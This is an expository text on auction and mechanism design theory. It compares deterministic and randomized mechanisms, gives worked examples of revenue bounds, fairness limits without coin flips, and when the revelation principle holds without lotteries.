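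Ronen's auction earns at least half as much as the best auction. The best auction's revenue is H + L, where H comes from the highest bidder and L comes from everyone else. Given the others' reports, the best auction offers the highest bidder a possibly random price that doesn't depend on that bidder's own report. Ronen's auction picks the best such price, so it earns at least H. It also earns at least L, because it could always charge the second-highest value, and no other bidder would pay more than that. It therefore earns at least the larger of H and L, which is at least half of their sum.

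The lookahead auction's guarantee can't be much better than half. Suppose bidder 1's value is always 10, while bidder 2's is 11 with probability 0.99 and 1,000 with probability 0.01. The lookahead auction sells only to the highest bidder, who is always bidder 2, so it earns 11 by charging 11 or an average of 10 by charging 1,000. A seller who asks bidder 2 for 1,000 and falls back on selling to bidder 1 for 10 earns 19.9 on average.

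Dobzinski and colleagues extend the idea to the two highest bidders. The seller runs the best auction for that pair, given the other reports. By the two-bidder result, a deterministic auction can earn as much from the pair as any lottery. This auction earns at least 3/5 as much as the best lottery for all the bidders, so the best lottery never earns more than 5/3 times as much as the best deterministic auction.

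To prove this, let H now be the best lottery's revenue from the two highest bidders and L its revenue from the rest. The seller could copy the lottery but cancel every sale outside the pair, which earns H. Dobzinski and colleagues also construct two auctions that, when neither price nor competition brings in more, sell to a randomly chosen member of the pair at the third-highest value. The better of these auctions earns at least L + H/3. Since (2/5)H + (3/5)(L + H/3) = (3/5)(L + H), either copying the lottery or running the better auction earns at least 3/5 of the best lottery's revenue.

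In 2011, X. Chen, Hu, Lu and Wang raised the guarantee to 0.622 for the deterministic version and to 0.731 for lotteries that look at more bidders, according to Caragiannis and colleagues. This approach is limited, because in some cases the best auction for the two highest bidders earns only 2/3 of the best revenue. These results put the worst ratio of deterministic to random revenue between 3/5 and 13/14. Ronen and Saberi proved that no ascending auction can guarantee more than 7/8 of the best revenue.

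### When the best auction is simple

Some correlated distributions cause none of these difficulties. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen extended Myerson's solution to affiliated values, where a high value for one bidder makes high values for the others more likely. The seller calculates each bidder's virtual value from the distribution of that bidder's value given the others' reports. This conditional distribution must be regular for every list of the others' reports, and a rise in one bidder's value must not raise a rival's virtual value. Under these conditions, no mechanism with lotteries earns more than giving the object to the bidder with the highest conditional virtual value, if it isn't negative, at the threshold price.

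In the example with values of 10 and 20, dividing each positive weight in the table by the probability of the profile gives the conditional virtual value. It is 7.5 for a bidder with a value of 10 whose rival also has a value of 10, and 20 for any bidder with a value of 20. A bidder with a value of 10 whose rival has a value of 20 has a conditional virtual value of −30, and so never wins.

*Beyond Independent Values* (Sheng and Guo, 2026) verifies the conditions for a large family of normal distributions with positive dependence. It applies the result to advertisers competing for a slot in a chatbot's answer, who all see the same conversation. In one example, two brands have average values of 45 and 35 cents, standard deviations of 13 and 12 cents, and a correlation of 0.7. If the second brand bids 61 cents, the seller's estimate of the first brand's value rises from 45 to 64.7 cents and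 the standard deviation falls from 13 to 9.3, so the seller can charge more with less risk of losing the sale.

An error in the estimated distribution can reduce revenue, but the auction remains DSIC and EPIR because it still uses a monotone allocation rule and threshold prices. Sheng and Guo tested the auction on bids generated by language models, and it earned 37.84 cents per auction, compared with 35.67 for Ronen's lookahead auction with the same estimates and 34.66 for Myerson's auction run as if values were independent. Their family of distributions excludes negative correlation, which may arise when the advertisers sell close substitutes.

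### Equal chances without a coin

Ruling out lotteries can prevent a seller from meeting goals other than revenue. Suppose two bidders have independent values, and the seller wants each to win with probability ½, whatever that bidder's own value. A fair coin toss does this and gives neither bidder a reason to lie, but no deterministic DSIC mechanism can do it.

Without a coin, bidder 1's chance of winning at a given v_1 has to come from bidder 2's value. For each v_1, the set of bidder 2's values against which bidder 1 wins must therefore have probability ½. By monotonicity, this set can only grow as v_1 rises, and since its probability stays at ½, it can grow only by a set of probability zero. Ignoring such differences, bidder 1 wins against the same set S_2 of bidder 2's values, whatever v_1 is. By the same argument, bidder 2 wins against a fixed set S_1 of bidder 1's values, which also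 has probability ½. With probability ½ × ½ = ¼, v_1 is in S_1 and v_2 is in S_2, so both bidders win the same object, which is impossible.

The argument works for any two positive probabilities, so two bidders can't both have a fixed chance of winning, however small.

With three bidders, a mechanism can give each bidder the same chance of winning, but that chance can be at most ¼. Liu and colleagues give a rule that reaches this limit. Call a value high if it is above the median of that bidder's distribution and low otherwise. Bidder 1 wins if bidder 2 is low and bidder 3 is high, bidder 2 wins if bidder 3 is low and bidder 1 is high, and bidder 3 wins if bidder 1 is low and bidder 2 is high. The eight combinations of high and low values are equally likely, and each bidder wins in two of them.

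| Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Nobody |
| High | High | Low | Bidder 2 |
| High | Low | High | Bidder 1 |
| High | Low | Low | Bidder 2 |
| Low | High | High | Bidder 3 |
| Low | High | Low | Bidder 3 |
| Low | Low | High | Bidder 1 |
| Low | Low | Low | Nobody |

Each of the three bidders wins in two cases, once with a high value and once with a low one. No bidder's report affects whether they win, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy if the object is free. The seller keeps the object a quarter of the time, whereas a lottery that gives each bidder a 1/3 chance would always allocate it.

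To see why the limit is ¼, consider which of bidder 2's values ever help bidder 1 to win and which ever help bidder 3. No value can do both. If it helped bidder 1 alongside some value of bidder 3's, and helped bidder 3 alongside some value of bidder 1's, then bidders 1 and 3 would both win when those three values came up together. Let y_1 be the probability that bidder 2's value is one that helps bidder 1. The probability that it helps bidder 3 is then at most 1 − y_1. Define y_2 in the same way for bidder 3's values that help bidder 2, and y_3 for bidder 1's values that help bidder 3. If c_i is bidder i's fixed chance of winning, then

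c_1 ≤ y_1(1 − y_2), c_2 ≤ y_2(1 − y_3), c_3 ≤ y_3(1 − y_1).

Multiplying these together bounds c_1c_2c_3 by a product of three terms of the form y(1 − y). Each term is at most ¼, so if the three chances are equal, each chance is also at most ¼.

For unequal chances, Liu and colleagues prove that a deterministic DSIC mechanism exists exactly when

1 − c_1 − c_2 − c_3 ≥ 2√(c_1c_2c_3).

If bidder 1 wins half the time and bidder 2 wins a quarter of the time, bidder 3 can win at most 6.7% of the time. If bidder 3 never wins (c_3 = 0), the condition only requires c_1 + c_2 ≤ 1, so bidders 1 and 2 can each win with probability ½. Bidder 3 must still report a value, which the seller uses in place of a coin flip.

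### Chances that rise with the value

Most auctions favour bidders with higher values, and even there lotteries can produce winning probabilities that deterministic DSIC mechanisms cannot. Suppose two bidders' values are independent and uniform between 0 and 100, and the seller tosses a coin to decide whether to run a second-price auction or give the object to bidder 1. Bidder 1 then wins with probability 0.55 if her value is 10, and bidder 2 wins with probability 0.25 if his value is 50.

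Liu and colleagues show that the seller could rearrange any deterministic DSIC auction with these chances, without changing them, so that each bidder wins against the rival's lowest values. Bidder 1 with a value of 10 would then win against every rival value below 55, and bidder 2 with a value of 50 would win against every rival value below 25. Both would win at the profile (10, 50), so no such auction exists. If both bidders' chances rise strictly with their values, the absence of such overlaps also guarantees that a deterministic DSIC auction exists. Srinivas Arigapudi had answered the corresponding question in 2018 for auctions that treat the bidders alike.

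### Dropping DSIC instead

A seller who requires only BIC can replace the coin flip with a deterministic rule. The seller can give the object to bidder 1 if both reports are in the same half of the range from 0 to 100, and to bidder 2 otherwise, and charge nothing. Each bidder wins with probability ½ whatever they report, as long as the other is honest. But the rule isn't DSIC, because a bidder 1 who learns that bidder 2's value is 30 wants to report less than 50.

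The equivalence theorem of Chen and colleagues shows that a rival's value can also replace the randomization in other BIC lotteries. The theorem requires that no single value have positive probability because, for example, a rival's value that is 100 with probability 0.8 couldn't replace a fair coin.

Chen and colleagues consider all the allocation rules that give each bidder the same average chances of winning as the lottery. If one of these rules leaves the winner to chance over some range of profiles, we can make one bidder slightly more likely to win at some of these profiles and slightly less likely at others without changing any average. The opposite changes also preserve the averages, so the rule is the midpoint between two other rules in the set. A rule that isn't a midpoint must therefore be deterministic, and they prove that the set always contains such a rule. The payments at each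 profile stay the same. The deterministic rule can also be chosen so that it never gives the object to a bidder who had no chance of winning it at that profile under the lottery.

In their proof, Gershkov and colleagues choose a rule from the same kind of set that is DSIC but usually random, whereas Chen and colleagues' rule is deterministic but often not monotone. The set may contain no rule that is both deterministic and DSIC, as happens when two bidders must have equal chances of winning.

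### Revenue and welfare together

A seller may care only about average revenue and welfare, and many different allocation rules can produce the same averages. But in Liu and colleagues' earlier example with values of 100, 10 and 1, no deterministic DSIC auction matches both averages of one BIC auction. The BIC auction sells to bidder 1 at (1, 1) but not at (10, 1), and also selling at (10, 1) would lower the price bidder 1 pays when their value is 100. The table compares the BIC auction with its closest deterministic DSIC alternatives, which differ only when neither value is 100.

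| Sales to bidder 1 when neither value is 100 | DSIC? | Revenue | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (10, 10) | No | 85 | 96.2275 |
| (10, 10) | Yes | 85.425 | 96.225 |
| (1, 1), (10, 1) and (10, 10) | Yes | 81.475 | 96.3025 |

In this example, making the auction DSIC lowers welfare by only 0.0025 and raises revenue. A DSIC lottery could match the original revenue and welfare exactly, by the equivalence that holds when lotteries are allowed. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that with two bidders and finitely many values, it is NP-hard to decide whether a deterministic auction can achieve a given pair of revenue and welfare. They can, however, approximate the best trade-offs to any desired accuracy.

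When values are continuous, independent and regular, deterministic DSIC auctions can achieve every Pareto-optimal combination that lotteries can. If the bidders' values also come from the same distribution, and that distribution satisfies a further condition on its shape, these auctions can achieve every combination that lotteries can, including wasteful ones. All uniform distributions satisfy the condition.

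Liu and colleagues' proof uses the fact that when bidders are alike, revenue and welfare depend only on the sum of the bidders' chances of winning at each value. For example, a lottery might treat everyone with a value between 40 and 60 equally. A deterministic auction can instead give the object to the lowest-numbered bidder in that range. If this sells too often, the seller can refuse to sell to the others in the range when bidder 1's value is just below 40. Bidder 1 then sometimes stops a sale to someone else without winning, which makes the auction bossy in Mishra and Quadir's sense.

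## Does the revelation principle still hold when lotteries are ruled out?

The usual form of the principle fails, but a weaker form, which concerns only the designer's payoff, still holds if bidders have dominant strategies. In the standard proof, the designer plays each bidder's dominant action for them, and the resulting direct mechanism is deterministic as long as each value leads to a single action. But a bidder who is indifferent between two actions may pick one at random. The outcome is then random even though the rules are deterministic, so no deterministic direct mechanism can reproduce it.

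Suppose bidder 2, who values the object at 10, may buy it at a price of 10. If bidder 2 refuses, the seller offers it to bidder 1 at 4. Bidder 1's value is 6 or 12 with equal probability, so bidder 1 always accepts. Bidder 2 gets a payoff of zero either way and decides by tossing a coin. When bidder 1's value is 6, each bidder gets the object half the time. A direct mechanism that randomizes can do the same, but a deterministic one must choose the same winner every time the reports are 6 and 10.

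Strausz (2003), in *Deterministic mechanisms and the revelation principle*, showed that the classical principle breaks down when lotteries are ruled out. With one participant, this doesn't hurt the designer, because for any deterministic indirect mechanism, some deterministic direct mechanism gives at least as high a payoff. With more than one participant, direct mechanisms may be worse for the designer than indirect ones.

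### One buyer

Suppose a seller posts a price of 10 to a single buyer whose value is 10 or 20 with equal probability, and a buyer with a value of 10 buys only half the time. Average revenue is 7.5. Since a buyer with a value of 10 is indifferent between buying and not buying, the seller can instead use a direct mechanism that sells the object for 10 whether the buyer reports 10 or 20, which raises average revenue to 10.

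The same step works for any deterministic mechanism with one buyer. For each value, the seller picks their preferred action among those the buyer mixes over. Honest buyers are as well off as before and, as in the standard proof, can't gain by lying.

Jarman and Meisner note that with only one buyer, any best action is automatically dominant, because the buyer has no rivals to guess about. A deterministic mechanism that satisfies interim individual rationality also satisfies EPIR in this case, because there are no other reports to average over.

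### Two bidders who supply their own coin

Strausz's counterexample has two participants and an interim participation condition, so each must expect at least the payoff of staying out. According to Jarman and Meisner, the participants' own mixing guarantees them that payoff. A sale with capped payments works in a similar way.

Suppose two bidders are both known to value the object at 10, and the law caps each bidder's payment at 4. The seller charges each of them 4 and picks the winner with Walsh's game, in which each writes down 0 or 1 and bidder 1 wins if the numbers match. In equilibrium both choose at random, so each expects a payoff of 5 − 4 = 1. The seller earns 8.

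In a deterministic direct mechanism, each bidder has only one value to report, so the same bidder loses every time. That bidder would pay nothing to take part, and the seller earns at most 4. The method that works for one buyer fails here because, if the seller writes the pair (0, 0) into the rules, bidder 2 would pay 4 for nothing, so that bidder stays away. The cap matters because without it the seller could sell to one bidder for 10.

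If the bidders' values were independent and uniform between 9 and 11, the seller could use the values in place of the coins, as Chen and colleagues do, but the loser would still pay 4. Jarman and Meisner observe that a mechanism built from this kind of equivalence result can violate a condition that has to hold at every profile.

### Why dominant strategies help

A dominant mixture does at least as well as every alternative, including each action in the mixture, against every list of rival actions. Its payoff is a weighted average of those actions' payoffs, and an average can be at least as high as each of its terms only if they are all equal. So the actions in a dominant mixture all give the bidder the same payoff against any given list of rival actions, and each of them is dominant too.

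The seller can therefore replace the mixture with any of its actions, and the bidder will be no worse off whatever the others do. The seller can't do this in the capped sale, because neither number is dominant there, and so the coin toss isn't either.

The capped sale also shows why ex post incentive compatibility is not enough. There is only one profile of values, and at that profile each bidder's coin toss is a best reply to the other's coin toss but not to a rival who always writes 0. Gan, Hu and Weng (2022) draw this distinction in *Optimal Contingent Delegation* when they rely on Jarman and Meisner's result. In their model, a headquarters makes one decision for each of two divisions without using payments, and it considers only deterministic DSIC rules. They take direct mechanisms to be enough provided that each report is a best reply to any strategy of the other division.

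### Which ties matter?

Some definitions of a dominant strategy also require it to be strictly better than each alternative against at least one list of rival actions. Under such a definition, a bidder has at most one dominant strategy, because if one strategy is sometimes strictly better than another, the other can't be dominant. A mixed strategy can't be dominant either, because if it is never worse than the actions it mixes over, it always does exactly as well as each of them. Bidder 2 in the opening example then has no dominant strategy. Whenever every bidder has one, those strategies are pure, and the standard proof yields a deterministic direct mechanism.

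Defining dominance strictly would remove the problem, but that definition is awkward for direct mechanisms. At a posted price of 50, a buyer with a value of 60 strictly prefers "yes" to "no". In the direct version, reports of 60 and 80 always lead to the same purchase, so truthful reporting is not strictly dominant. The DSIC inequality allows ties, and if indirect mechanisms allow them too, bidders can mix. Jarman and Meisner define dominance strictly, yet their proof deals with bidders who mix over several dominant actions, which can exist only if ties are allowed.

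Many ties are harmless. *Mechanism Designs for Stochastic Resources for Renewable Energy Integration* (2012) studies auctions in which wind and solar generators report the probability distribution of their future output. The buyer compares bids by a single number, such as expected output. A generator that will produce 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability can report that it will produce 0.5 with certainty, without changing the winner or the payments. Every report with the true average is dominant. If the buyer wants the true distributions for other purposes, it can keep its formula secret until the bids are in, which makes honesty the only dominant strategy. However, the generators then can't tell whether they might lose money by taking part.

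Ties are a problem when the tied actions affect someone else differently. Bidder 2's coin toss decides whether bidder 1 gets an offer. In the model of Gan and colleagues, a division wants its decision to be as close as possible to its ideal, so a division with an ideal of 0.5 is indifferent between 0.4 and 0.6. Headquarters wants the two divisions' decisions to fit together, so it may strongly prefer one of them.

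### Picking the best action at each profile

Jarman and Meisner extend Strausz's payoff result to several participants. They assume that there are finitely many values, actions and outcomes, that participants play dominant strategies, and that the constraints must hold whatever the other participants do. They show that if a deterministic indirect mechanism produces a random result because participants mix, then some deterministic direct mechanism satisfies the same constraints and gives the designer at least as high a payoff at every profile of values.

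In their proof, the designer picks a favorite combination of actions for each profile separately, from those the mixtures could have produced. They conclude that a direct mechanism can deliver the chosen results because the actions are all dominant.

The opening example shows a gap in this step. Suppose the seller wants to maximize welfare. When bidder 1's value is 6, the seller picks "accept" for bidder 2, who values the object more. When bidder 1's value is 12, the seller picks "refuse", and bidder 1 buys at 4. A bidder 1 with a value of 6 can therefore report 12, buy the object for 4 and gain 2. Bidder 2's action now depends on bidder 1's report, which was impossible in the original mechanism because bidder 2 didn't know bidder 1's value. Dominance ensures only that bidder 1 can't gain by deviating while bidder 2's action is fixed, and here a false report changes that action.

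The table shows average welfare for the mixture and for three ways of replacing it.

| Bidder 1's value | Bidder 2 tosses a coin | Best action at each profile | Bidder 2 always accepts | Bidder 2 always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 12 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Average | 9.5 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Is honesty dominant? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

A seller who could change prices could fix the third column by charging bidder 1 a price of 8 instead of 4. But Jarman and Meisner take the set of possible outcomes as given. If the only possible sales are to bidder 2 at 10 and to bidder 1 at 4, no deterministic DSIC mechanism matches the coin toss at both values, so the second part of the proposition is false as stated.

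The revelation principle can fail for revenue even when the seller may set any price. Suppose bidder 1's value is again 6 or 12, and bidder 2, whose value is 1, decides whether bidder 1 faces a price of 5 or 11. Bidder 2 is indifferent and tosses a coin. Revenue averages 2.5 if bidder 1's value is 6 and 8 if it is 12. Bidder 2 would pay at most 1, so to earn at least 2.5 in the first case, a deterministic DSIC and EPIR mechanism has to sell to bidder 1 for at most 6. A bidder 1 with a value of 12 can then also buy for at most 6, so the seller earns less than 8 in the second case.

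### One action for each bidder and value

The argument works again if the seller picks one action for each possible value of each bidder and keeps to it whatever the others report. In the opening example, the seller can pick "accept", which gives welfare of 10, or "refuse", which gives average welfare of 9. The seller picks "accept", which beats the 9.5 from the coin toss.

When bidders mix over dominant actions, some choice of a single action for each bidder and value gives the designer at least as high an average payoff as the mixture. Suppose that before the sale, each bidder draws an action for every value they might have, using the probabilities in their mixture, and later plays the one for their actual value. At any profile of values, each combination of actions is as likely as before, so the designer's average payoff stays the same. Together, the draws form a plan with one action for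 each bidder and value. The designer's average payoff from the mixtures is a weighted average of the payoffs from the possible plans, so at least one plan does as well or better. Every action in that plan is dominant, so the standard proof turns it into a deterministic DSIC direct mechanism. The argument also holds when the values are correlated, because the draws are independent of the values.

The designer can fix one bidder's action at one value, choosing whichever gives the higher average payoff while everyone else still mixes, and then move on to the next. No step lowers the average. With three bidders, ten possible values each and two tied actions at each value, this takes thirty comparisons, although there are more than a billion possible plans. Every step relies on dominance, which ensures that fixing one bidder's action doesn't give the others a reason to change theirs.

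If a deterministic mechanism gives every bidder a dominant strategy, pure or mixed, then some deterministic DSIC direct mechanism gives the designer at least as high an expected payoff under the designer's beliefs about bidders' values. The payoff can be revenue, welfare or anything else that depends on the values, the winner and the payments.

That covers the usual problem of finding the mechanism with the highest expected payoff. In principle it is also enough for Gan and colleagues, because their headquarters maximizes an expected payoff. However, the argument above assumes finitely many values, and their divisions have a continuous range of ideals.

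The choice of plan depends on the designer's beliefs because neither plan gives higher welfare at every profile. If bidder 1's value is 12 with probability greater than two-thirds, "refuse" gives higher average welfare than "accept". Each plan is DSIC under any beliefs, but a designer with the wrong beliefs may choose the worse one.

A designer who doesn't want to rely on a distribution may also judge mechanisms by something other than an average, and *Stable Mechanisms* (Feng and Liu, 2026) mentions regret as one natural criterion. Regret is the gap between what the seller earns and what they could have earned by knowing the values. In the example where bidder 2 chooses between prices of 5 and 11, the coin toss leaves an average regret of 3.5 if bidder 1's value is 6 and 4 if it is 12. Under any deterministic DSIC and EPIR mechanism, regret is at least 5 in one of these two cases. If the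 mechanism sells to bidder 1 at a value of 6, the seller earns at most 6 when the value is 12, for a regret of at least 6. If it doesn't, the seller earns at most 1 when the value is 6, for a regret of at least 5. A seller who minimizes the worst regret would therefore prefer the indirect mechanism, provided that bidder 2 really tosses the coin.

Bidders have more opportunities to randomize in multi-round auctions because they can do so again at every stage. *A revelation principle for obviously strategy-proof implementation* addresses this for obvious dominance, Li's stricter condition. Its main result for deterministic rules still holds when players randomize, under new solution concepts designed for this purpose.

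### Why EPIR survives

Every outcome of the chosen plan could also have occurred under the original mixtures, so if no bidder could end up with a negative payoff before, none can now. Jarman and Meisner's version of this argument is that when participation has to be worthwhile whatever the others do, a bidder can't mix over an action that might leave them worse off than staying out.

The same reasoning applies to other limits that must hold in every outcome. Jarman and Meisner developed their result for a buyer whose fixed procurement budget must be enough however the purchase turns out. If the budget covers every outcome of a mixture, it also covers the one the buyer selects.

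The replacement can still hurt a bidder. In the opening example, when bidder 2 tosses a coin, bidder 1's expected payoff is 1 if her value is 6 and 4 if it is 12. Once bidder 2 always accepts, bidder 1 gets zero. This satisfies EPIR but might violate an interim condition.

Suppose the rules also require bidder 1 to pay a fee of 1, whether or not they get the object. Accepting the offer at 4 is still dominant. If bidder 2 tosses a coin, a bidder 1 with a value of 6 expects ½ × 2 − 1 = 0, which just satisfies interim individual rationality. If bidder 2 always accepts, bidder 1 pays the fee without getting the object and would rather stay out. If bidder 2 always refuses, bidder 1 is willing to take part, but average welfare is only 9.

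With these prices and this fee, no other deterministic DSIC mechanism does better, because bidder 1 prefers buying at either value and would make whichever report led to a sale. The indirect mechanism, with welfare of 9.5, therefore beats every deterministic direct one. So the payoff result can fail even with dominant strategies. The averaging argument finds a plan that is good for the designer on average, but removing the coin toss may violate an interim condition that depends on it. EPIR would have excluded this sale, since bidder 1 sometimes pays the fee and gets nothing.

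### Who breaks the ties?

When we replace a mixture with the designer's favourite action, we assume that an indifferent bidder will choose that action. The revelation principle relies on a similar assumption even when lotteries are allowed. In *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, Whitmeyer (2026) proves that, under Bayesian equilibrium, the principle holds in every setting only if the designer judges each mechanism by its best equilibrium.

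One reason is that a direct mechanism leaves out options that nobody uses, like the earlier option for bidder 2 to name a price. In one of Whitmeyer's examples, two agents each report a private 0 or 1, and "both lie" is an equilibrium because each does worse if only one of them lies. Adding a third message that is always better than lying eliminates this equilibrium, although nobody ends up sending that message.

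Whitmeyer also shows that unrestricted payments largely remove the difficulty when values are private and independent. The designer adds side payments that average zero for every report when the others are honest, but are large enough to eliminate every dishonest equilibrium. For example, a bidder might pay 100 if both bidders report high values or both report low ones, and receive 100 otherwise. An honest bidder can then lose far more than the object is worth, so these payments violate EPIR.

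In the opening example, a much smaller payment is enough. The seller can offer the object to bidder 2 at 9.99, which makes accepting strictly better than refusing. This avoids the need for a coin toss, and the seller gives up one cent.
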